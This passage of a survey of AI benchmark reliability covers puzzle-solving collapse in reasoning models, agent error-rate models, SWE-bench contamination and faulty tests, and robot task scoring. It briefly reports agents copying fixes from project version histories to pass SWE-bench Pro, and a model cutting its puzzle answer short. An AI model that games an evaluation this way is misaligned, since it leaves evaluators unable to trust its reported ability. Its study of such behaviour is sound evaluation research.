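River Crossing moves may be harder to choose. A short rule gives every next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while in River Crossing the solver has to look ahead to see who can safely cross. Shojaee and colleagues doubt this explanation because there are far fewer possible 11-move crossings to search than 255-move Hanoi solutions, but a model that knows the Hanoi rule doesn't need to search. They suspect instead that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training. That would make the failure resemble GPT-4's on uncommon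 cipher shifts, but nobody counted the River Crossing examples the way McCoy and colleagues counted examples for ciphers.

A constant error rate does not quite fit the Tower of Hanoi either. The shortest eight-disk solution consists of eight five-disk transfers and seven moves of the three larger disks. At a constant error rate, a model that completes 95% of five-disk puzzles should complete about 66% of eight-disk ones (0.95^8). Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost none, and its first error typically came around move 40 or 50. With 12 disks it sometimes failed before move 50, yet with 10 disks it got past move 100. The error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

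Random word choice was not the main cause of the errors. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes this randomness, and its accuracy still collapsed. It solved the eight-disk puzzle in none of its attempts at temperature zero, but in 18.2% of them at the normal setting. An evaluator who tested only at temperature zero would have recorded a complete failure on a puzzle the model could sometimes solve.

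The researchers also put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it. The evidence is weaker for Checker Jumping, because the supplied algorithm was a trial-and-error search, and a model following it would still have had to explore many dead ends.

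### From moves to minutes

The constant-risk model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, applies the same reasoning to agents, with minutes of human work in place of moves. If an agent's half-life is h, its chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

If the chance of error is the same at every step, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 80% becomes 64% and 50% becomes 25%. A puzzle solver that gets each move right 99% of the time has a half-life of 69 moves, meaning it has a 50% chance of making that many moves without an error. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 31 moves with five disks, which is less than half of one half-life, and at least 1,023 moves with ten disks, which is almost 15 half-lives.

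The formula also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, put these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data.

People's results fit a constant failure rate less well. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. A constant rate would predict about 6% for tasks eight times as long, but they completed more than 20%.

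In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for AI agents too. A new fit to METR's results used the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k determines how the risk changes. The risk is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete about 9% of eight-hour tasks instead of 0.4%, but only 86% of five-minute tasks instead of 94%.

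*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish that agents become more reliable once they are well into a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the rest. It completes 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate fitted to the one-hour result would predict only 4% at four hours, so the risk of failure appears to fall, although it is constant within every task. A similar pattern can arise even when the risk rises during each task.

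Running each task twice helps, because the chance that both runs succeed depends on how much tasks differ. But Zhao points out that this still assumes the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this assumption by giving two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths, one with twice as many steps as the other. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the shared first steps in the longer version.

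Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect, about half of it in one of the two models. The Tower of Hanoi results look similar. Models made errors in a large puzzle on moves they could make reliably in a small one, so multiplying the success rates of short pieces overestimates how well a model will do on the whole puzzle.

### Impossible crossings and long answers

The most damaging criticism of the Apple paper concerned River Crossing. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three. The Apple paper's original version included such puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure. These zeros were task artifacts and carry no information about any model. Shojaee and colleagues removed them from the revised version. But three pairs can cross in a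 boat for two, so this fault does not explain the failures on that 11-move puzzle.

Lawsen's second objection was that long solutions exceed the output limit. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, more than the 64,000 allowed. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all sizes above 12. The limit cannot have caused the failures at eight disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,600 tokens.

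Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models ended their answers early without being cut off. In another user's test, one model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Some answers may have ended that way, but stopping early does not explain wrong moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. A full solution has 32,767 moves and would take about 330,000 tokens. The models wrote the program with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

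This agrees with Shojaee and colleagues' own test, in which giving the models the algorithm made no difference. The models already knew the method but could not reliably carry it out move by move. Since the Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise, the models may well have memorized it. Asking for a River Crossing program would have been a more informative test, because the models failed at that puzzle even when the solution was too short for accumulated slips to be the obvious cause.

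In Blocks World, the prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. Lawsen notes that finding a shortest solution is much harder than finding a valid one, so models that followed the prompt attempted a harder task than the one graded.

### The puzzles repeated

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, it asked the model for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer was not the cause. Accumulated errors could still explain the failures, because solving eight disks takes 255 correct moves.

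The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns, but this worked worse, with trouble starting at just four disks. The copies made mostly legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Four disks need only 15 moves, so the copies probably failed because they lacked a shared plan rather than because mistakes gradually accumulated.

Results on River Crossing changed completely once all the puzzles had solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty when the boat held two, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

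The 100-pair puzzle should be easier than the five-pair one because its boat holds four, so one pair can take another across, come back and repeat this until everyone has crossed. This takes 197 crossings, but they all follow the same routine. Five pairs is the most that can cross in a boat for three, and the solution has no such simple loop. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles, and even across versions of the same puzzle. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would complete all 197 crossings only 14% of the time, so Gemini's error rate on this routine must have been much lower than 1% per move.

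So the early failures on three pairs came from the limits of particular models, not of language models in general. The comparison doesn't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at planning or had seen more of these puzzles in training.

Newer models solve harder versions of these puzzles but still fail beyond some level of difficulty. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles at five or more levels of difficulty. Only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did well on River Crossing beyond the lowest levels. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level. The Apple paper had already made these puzzles famous, so some of the improvement could come from training on them.

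Utsho and colleagues take abrupt collapse as a sign of brittle heuristics because they expect a model with a real algorithm to decline gradually. Their own formula for success, p^L, contradicts this, since it falls abruptly when each level makes the solution much longer. The differences between puzzles are better evidence against a single ability. For example, GPT-5 Pro was far ahead on logical satisfiability problems, while DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest level of Rubik's Cube. If a single ability determined success, the models should rank in the same order on every puzzle, although luck could explain some of these differences if there were few attempts per level.

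Complete failures can also disappear quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles in each of three sets: very hard Sudokus, hard mazes and a type called Snowflake. After 200 failures, the 95% upper limit on a model's success rate is 1.5%, so the true rates were zero or close to it. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of the first 50 Sudokus, 26% of the mazes and all of the Snowflake puzzles. It ran out of tokens on 14 of the 23 Sudokus it failed, so a larger budget might have raised its score.

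Tools make a bigger difference on long calculations. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on problems with an adjustable number of reasoning steps. Without tools, Sol solved all ten 15-step problems and Opus solved six of ten, but accuracy collapsed at 127 and 255 steps. When the models could write and run code, Sol solved all 50 of the 127-step problems and Opus solved 49. At 255 steps, Sol solved 44 of the 46 problems it completed, and Opus solved 49 of 50.

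Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, which was reasonable because they wanted to measure the model's own reasoning. But, as with the ciphers, the resulting scores of zero do not apply to an agent that can run code.

### Blocks with meaningless names

Researchers can use the planning version of Blocks World, usually written Blocksworld, to test whether models depend on familiar words. They describe the puzzle in a formal language that lists the objects, the facts about them, and the conditions and effects of every action. They disguise it by replacing names such as "stack" and "clear" with meaningless ones. This is a meaning-preserving variant, since the same sequence of actions solves both versions. Classical planners, programs that search for a plan using only the formal rules, do equally well on both.

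*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) recounts that early language models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks, and that some solved none of the disguised ones. The usual test puzzles had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. When a model solved some ordinary puzzles but no disguised ones, the natural explanation was that it relied on the words and had no general method of planning.

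Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on much harder tasks, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. They created 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including package delivery and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and checked each plan with a program. The models had no tools. The table shows how many tasks they solved.

| Solver | Blocksworld (45) | Blocksworld, disguised | All domains (360) | All domains, disguised |
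|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of its successes when familiar names were removed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, lost less than 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also came within three tasks of a prize-winning planner that had 30 minutes per task. Dependence on familiar words therefore explains much of DeepSeek-R1's record but very little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

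Recognising the disguised domains seems to have made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone, and never recognised the other four. With the disguise, it lost seven of 104 successes in the domains it recognised and seven of 141 in the others. Because the tasks were new, the model also probably didn't rely on memorised plans, though it could still have remembered a method. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, which works for any number of blocks.

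The length of some plans is further evidence of reliable execution. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a task in which lifts carry passengers between floors. A model would need 99.96% accuracy on each step to have even a 50% chance of completing a plan that long.

Names had a stronger effect in other recent results. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the facts in Blocksworld puzzles with solutions of at most 12 steps. As that share rose from zero to 100%, a language model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused, but it proposed more actions that were malformed or impossible in the current position. By contrast, replacing names barely affected results on the security challenges that Honarvar and colleagues rewrote.

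A fall of this size could come from a small loss of accuracy at each step. On a ten-step plan, 67.5% success corresponds to 96% accuracy per step, and 40.0% corresponds to 91%. On a 100-step plan, a similar loss, from 99% to 95% per step, would reduce success from 37% to 0.6%. GPT-4.1's fall from 20 solved tasks to none is good evidence that the names helped it, but the model may still have had a method without them.

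## Software repair on SWE-bench Verified

Software repair lacks the complete rules that let a program check a Blocksworld plan exactly, so its best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, relies on tests that programmers wrote for their own projects. Released in 2023, SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) counts 850 tasks from the web framework Django alone.

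Each task begins with a real report of a bug that the project's programmers have since fixed. The agent receives the report and the project's code repository as it stood before the fix. After the agent has changed the code, a program runs hidden tests. Some check the repair, because they failed before the human fix and passed after it. The rest passed both before and after, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

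According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 that seemed to have clear descriptions and fair tests. Task artifacts can still affect both successes and failures. The fixes have been public for years, so a model may succeed because it saw them in training, and it may fail because a test requires details that the bug report doesn't mention.

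### Naming the faulty file without the code

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, asked ten models to name a file that needed changing, given a bug report and the name of the project but no code or list of files. An answer counted only if it exactly matched a file in the human fix. The average Verified task has about 760 Python files to choose from. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3, which did best on Verified, and the average after removing reports that contained file paths or import statements.

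| Source of the tasks | Average | OpenAI's o3 | Average without path clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 76% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63.5% | 69% | 56.8% |
| Newer tasks from SWE-bench projects | 50.0% | 59% | 39.0% |
| Other popular Python projects | 50.4% | 55% | 37.4% |
| RefactorBench (restructuring code) | 34.2% | 43% | 32.7% |
| Projects in the language C# | 25.1% | 30% | 12.1% |

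The last two rows are weak evidence of memorisation because their tasks differ from Verified in other ways. RefactorBench instructions average only about 15 tokens, against 451 for a Verified bug report, and the C# tasks use a different programming language. The 3.5-point gap between Verified and the other SWE-bench tasks is within sampling error, because the second group has only 200 tasks, so it gives little support to Liang and colleagues' view that models know the curated 500 tasks especially well. The 17-point gap between Verified and newer tasks from the same projects is too large to be sampling error.

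A model could do well on this test without remembering any of the fixes. The machine-learning library scikit-learn keeps its code for ridge regression in ridge.py, so a report about ridge regression almost contains the file's name. An experienced user of the library could guess the file too, and we would call that expertise. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) measures how much such names help. When a system was given only the report and the file paths, its first choice was right 35.8% of the time in repositories whose paths shared many words with the reports, and 21.4% of the time in the others.

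But familiarity with the projects doesn't explain the whole pattern. If it did, models would do better on newer tasks from SWE-bench projects than on tasks from other popular projects, unless both groups were equally familiar. They averaged about 50% on both. Most of the advantage is therefore on the older tasks, whose fixes were more likely to be in the training data. Newer tasks might also be harder for other reasons, such as files that the projects added or moved after a model was trained.

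### Reproducing the human fix

Liang and colleagues tested more directly whether models had memorized the fixes. They deleted the functions that the human fix had changed, gave eight models the rest of the file and the bug report, and asked for the missing functions. They counted how many of the five-token sequences in each answer also appeared in the human version. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks and 18.2% on newer tasks from the same projects. The overlap varied widely between models, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached only 3.6% on Verified.

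Any correct solution shares some text with the human fix, so the researchers also compared each answer with the faulty code. On the newer tasks, six of the eight models wrote code slightly closer to the faulty version than to the fix, as we would expect from models that had seen the old code but not the fix.

In another test, the models saw only the code leading up to a change and no bug report. They reproduced at least one changed block word for word in 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks. A model can't work out a repair to a bug it knows nothing about, so these matches suggest memory. But some changed blocks may be short and predictable, and the published rates cover only Verified, so it is unclear how many of the matches required memory.

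Remembering a patch isn't always enough to solve a task. *BenchChecker* (2026) notes that a model that looks in the wrong place won't apply its memorised patch where it belongs. Finding the right place is a large part of the work on this benchmark. More than 80% of Verified tasks require changing only one file, and *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 inspected only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved.

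### The same repositories in disguise

Changing a task's wording and code without changing its meaning can show how much agents depend on familiar code. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions within files and rewrote the code near the bug. They ran the projects' tests on the reordered and rewritten versions to confirm that working features still worked and the bug was still there.

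| Model | Original | Disguised | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 25% |

The Gemini row covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure in training. In every row, the agent still solved most of the tasks it had solved before they were disguised, so familiar surface details explain only a minority of its successes. A remembered repair idea could still help, because the disguise doesn't change the bug.

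Renaming had the largest effect of any single change, lowering the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the report lowered them by at most 2.0. The agents' extra effort went mostly into navigating the codebase. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch.

The losses may also have occurred partly because the renaming removed useful descriptions as well as cues to memorized code. The new names were plausible words with different meanings, so Django's QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. Even a programmer who had never seen Django would find a collection of database queries faster under the name QuerySet.

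To separate the two, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. Losing 24% of its successes, as it did on Verified, would have meant losing only four or five tasks here, and chance could hide a loss that small.

The number of actions is better evidence. Disguising the code made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions on Verified but only 8% more on the new tasks. If the new names were just harder to work with, they should have slowed the agent about equally on both. The agent was apparently familiar with the original Verified code and lost that advantage when the names changed.

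### Correct repairs that the tests reject

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the human solution. For example, one task was to improve a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the human programmers had created but the bug report did not mention, so an agent that solved the problem but gave its function a different name failed.

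In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, the programmers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three problems at once. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the 82 faulty tasks would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. The audit left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so it could not show how often weak tests accept a bad repair.

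If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so faulty tests could have caused most of the remaining failures.

The environment can also cause failures. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. Often a test needs internet access or the wrong software version is installed. Agents run elsewhere had already solved 11 of those 16 at least once.

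### Passing a test that should be impossible

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new Django setting called edit_only, which the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting with this name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and it included the setting in its solution.

The model may have learned this from Django's public release notes rather than from a copy of the benchmark. Either way, a good programmer who didn't know it could fix the reported bug and still fail. Passing such a task is therefore better evidence that the model had seen this information than that it is skilled, and failing is very little evidence of anything.

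OpenAI then looked for exposure across the benchmark. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out details. Other models judged how much new information about the task each answer contained and whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of the original descriptions or fixes for some tasks.

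Some of the examples are stronger evidence than others that the models had seen the tasks before. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change for a Django login task, but its prompt included part of the task description, which suggested most of the fix. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and the name of the benchmark, yet it returned the description, the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change, which it could not have guessed. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered, so the examples don't show how much this exposure raised the scores.

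In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It concluded that further score gains increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark during training, and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

### Newer tests and lower scores

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The top score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and stopped recommending it. A review by human-supervised AI agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%).

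These numbers also show that a broken task is not always a structural zero. A score of 80.3% means that a model passed about 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and at least 105 if the engineers were right. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, which the engineers gave as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Agents may also have found solutions in the environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied fixes from the projects' version histories. Epoch AI prevents this on Verified by deleting the later history and blocking internet access.

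Continually adding recent tasks can also limit contamination. *SWE-rebench* (2025) does this automatically, and runs every model five times with the same agent software. Chen and colleagues took their 110 new tasks from the March 2026 SWE-rebench set. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.3% on the new tasks.

We can't attribute all 29.5 points to contamination. Disguising the Verified repositories lowered the model's score by 11.2 points, which is a rough estimate of how much it gained from familiar code. The rest may come from fixes the model still remembered despite the disguise, but also from harder tasks, vaguer reports or stricter tests. Reviewers chose the Verified tasks for their clarity, so we would expect even an agent that had seen neither set to score lower on the new tasks.

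Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode that also changes the grading. Experienced maintainers of open-source projects write the criteria, which cover whether they would accept the change into their own code. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard again in October and gives results for the same models on both versions.

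| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% on version 2.0 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison. Each solution earns a weighted score for the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails an essential one. The average therefore combines complete failures with partial credit and is not the share of tasks the model solved.

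The human solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the grading is stricter. Both differences would lower scores even without contamination. Five of the six models stayed in the same order, as expected if the scores reflect a single ability, although three of them had nearly equal scores on version 1.1. SWE-2 fell from third place to last. It might have been tuned to tasks like the old ones, or it might be weaker at large changes, but the two averages are not enough to tell which.

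Regularly refreshed task sets allow a better comparison as they age. Suppose a new model could have seen the March 2026 tasks in training but an older model could not, and neither could have seen a later set. If the new model is generally better, it should lead on both sets. A much larger lead on the March tasks would suggest that it had seen them in training. The comparison works best if the two sets are about equally hard, because the gap between two models can shrink when a task is too hard or too easy for both.

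### How many runs a "never" needs

Most results on these benchmarks come from a single run per task. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran an agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, eight times on each of 128 repair tasks. The tasks come from a different collection, Berth, but also consist of real bug reports with hidden tests.

The agent solved 10 tasks in all eight runs, 35 in only some runs and 83 in none. Overall, it succeeded in 19.5% of its runs. With the same chance of success on every task, it would have left only 22 or 23 tasks unsolved, so luck alone does not explain the 83.

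Luck can still explain why an agent fails a particular task in all eight runs. Nguyen points out that an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task in each run has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of failing all eight. The table extends the calculation.

| Success probability per run | No success in 8 runs | No success in 16 runs | No success in 64 runs | Runs needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
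| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 299 |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% | 59 |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | 29 |
| 25% | 10% | 1% | about 0% | 11 |

The probability that an unsolved task is really a 10% task is a different quantity from the 43%, because it also depends on how common 10% tasks are. We can estimate that from all 128 tasks together. A beta distribution of success probabilities with a mean of 19.5%, fitted to produce 83 unsolved tasks, also predicts nine or ten tasks solved in all eight runs, close to the ten that Nguyen observed. It gives the unsolved tasks an average success probability of about 1.2% and predicts that eight more runs per task would solve about six of them at least once.

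That prediction can be checked against Nguyen's data. Two modified versions of the agent made a combined eight further runs on each of the 83 tasks. They solved seven tasks at least once, in 10 of 664 runs (1.5%). Nguyen does not credit the modifications with making these seven tasks solvable, because the original agent would probably have solved a few of the 83 tasks with more runs.

According to the same fitted curve, only about three of the 83 tasks have a success probability of 10% or more, while about 50 are below 0.1%. Those 50 are practically impossible for this agent, even though the curve doesn't include a separate group of impossible tasks. The estimate of 50 depends on the shape of the curve near zero, which eight runs per task can hardly test.

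More time would not have helped much. Of the small agent's unsolved runs on Nguyen's workstation, 93% ended with a patch that the tests rejected, and only 0.4% reached the time limit. Either the agent or the tests could be responsible for the rejections. Nguyen confirmed that each task's human fix passed and that the unchanged code failed, but OpenAI's faulty tasks would pass the same check.

Results from a larger model rule out impossible tests as the reason the small agent failed some tasks. On 26 other Berth tasks, agents built on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 11 at least once. The small agent solved only five, all among those 11. Since the other six can be solved, the small agent's failures on them are consistent with a threshold on general ability.

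The small agent failed 76 of the 83 tasks in all 16 runs, so running it again would add little information about most of them. An engineer could read the rejected patches to tell whether the agent had misunderstood the bug or fixed it in a way the tests did not allow.

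## Household and robot tasks

Many robot benchmarks record how much of each task the robot completed as well as whether it succeeded, whereas hidden software tests only accept or reject a repair. One is BEHAVIOR 2026, a simulation of 100 household tasks that take people almost six minutes on average. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* gives results on every task for a system that combines learned policies, which turn camera images into movements, with a vision-language model that detects mistakes and suggests corrections. The system completed 454 of 1,000 task instances, ten for each task.

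| Task | Instances completed | Average share of goal conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Cook hot dogs | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Make microwave popcorn | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Store food | 1 of 10 | 84% |
| Wash a baseball cap | 6 of 10 | 65% |
| Assemble gift baskets | 0 of 10 | 65% |
| Cook bacon | 2 of 10 | 61% |
| Box books for storage | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Make pizza | 0 of 10 | 0% |

The system completed eleven tasks in all ten instances and twelve in none. If every task had the same 45.4% chance of success, we would expect less than one task of either kind, so luck does not explain these counts. But they could arise without a separate group of impossible tasks. If success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, every number of successes from zero to ten would be equally likely, so about nine tasks would have no successes and about nine would have ten.

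Many of the zeros also depended on the version of the system. With one policy for all tasks, the system failed every attempt at 30 tasks. Choosing a policy and settings for each task reduced this number to 20, and adding the corrections reduced it to 12. The same simulated robot could therefore do at least 18 of the original 30 tasks, although a few of the new successes may be luck.

The scores may be somewhat too high because the researchers selected the records from several batches of runs. The full system scored 32.05% on the official hidden instances, where a memory limit forced the team to use a much smaller vision-language model. But the version without any such model also scored lower on the hidden instances, at 30.95% compared with 40.6% on the public ones.

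### What partial credit can show

On ten of the twelve tasks with no successes, the robot still earned partial credit, meeting 7% to 65% of the goal conditions. It could therefore do some of what these tasks required, but the average doesn't show whether it lacked a skill for the rest.

Suppose, for example, that the gift-basket task had ten conditions and the robot met each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete the whole task only 1.3% of the time (0.65^10) and have an 87% chance of failing all ten instances, even though it lacked no single skill. But the average would also be 65% if the robot met the same conditions every time and could never meet the others. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know which conditions failed in each instance. If the same ones always failed, a missing skill would be more likely, whereas different failures each time would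 suggest occasional slips.

Partial credit can also make a near miss look like a poor attempt. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 cases from many benchmarks. One household task was to clean a bar of soap and put it in the bath. A DeepSeek model cleaned the soap and placed it in "Bathtub", which met only one of three goal conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash first did the same, then moved the soap to "BathtubBasin" and met all three. Similarly, an agent could have done a lot of useful work on the pizza task and still scored zero if the goal conditions describe only the finished pizza.

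Credit for goals that must be met in order is more informative because it shows where an agent stopped. In CALVIN, a benchmark in which each sequence has five goals, five of the ten models reached the first goal in seven or eight of ten sequences, but they reached the third in anywhere from zero to seven. Across all ten models, 18 attempts reached the fourth goal, and nine of those reached the fifth.

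An agent may fail to get past a goal because of something that happened earlier. In one sequence, the DeepSeek model failed to carry a block and spent rounds 17 to 27 retrieving it. It completed the sequence in round 37 of 40, while Claude Opus 5.5 needed 18 rounds. With a limit of 35 rounds, the same attempt would have counted as a failure, even though the agent could do every step.

### Failed grasps and second tries

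*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated individual actions instead of goals. GPT-6 Astra controlled robots on 12 benchmarks by writing out numerical movements, and it stated the purpose of each action. A second copy of the model judged from camera images whether the action had achieved that purpose. These judgements agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 400 actions.

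Failed grasps were the most common problem. Choosing the wrong object, category or order accounted for only 0.2% of failed actions, but an action counted as a wrong choice only if it contradicted the purpose the agent had just stated. An agent that misunderstood the task and carried out the wrong plan as stated would make no such error. Misunderstanding may partly explain why about a quarter of the runs without any failed action still failed the task.

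Robots can often recover from an error, unlike the models in the Apple puzzles, where one illegal move ended the attempt. About half (49.8%) of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs contained at least one failed action, and it eventually recovered from 57.7% of failed actions. Multiplying the success rates of individual actions would therefore underestimate its chance of completing a task.

But retrying may not be enough. The team behind the household record also had a real robot make filter coffee. After a failed attempt to pick up the filter, the unchanged policy succeeded on only 14 of 100 retries. With an added small network trained to use the history of the failure, the robot succeeded on 94 of 100. A policy can therefore keep failing at a step that the robot's arm and gripper are able to perform.

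### Finding a bowl without looking

An agent can also succeed without the skill that a benchmark is supposed to test. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household games, with tasks such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, the agent receives the task, a description of what it sees, its last two steps and a list of allowed actions. An agent that finds and cleans the bowl seems to have searched the room, noticed the bowl and kept track of its actions.

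Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, showed that a short script can do without most of this. It works in three steps:

1. It ranks the places in a room by how often the target object appeared in each kind of place in the training games.
2. It visits them in that order, opens anything closed and checks whether the target is there.
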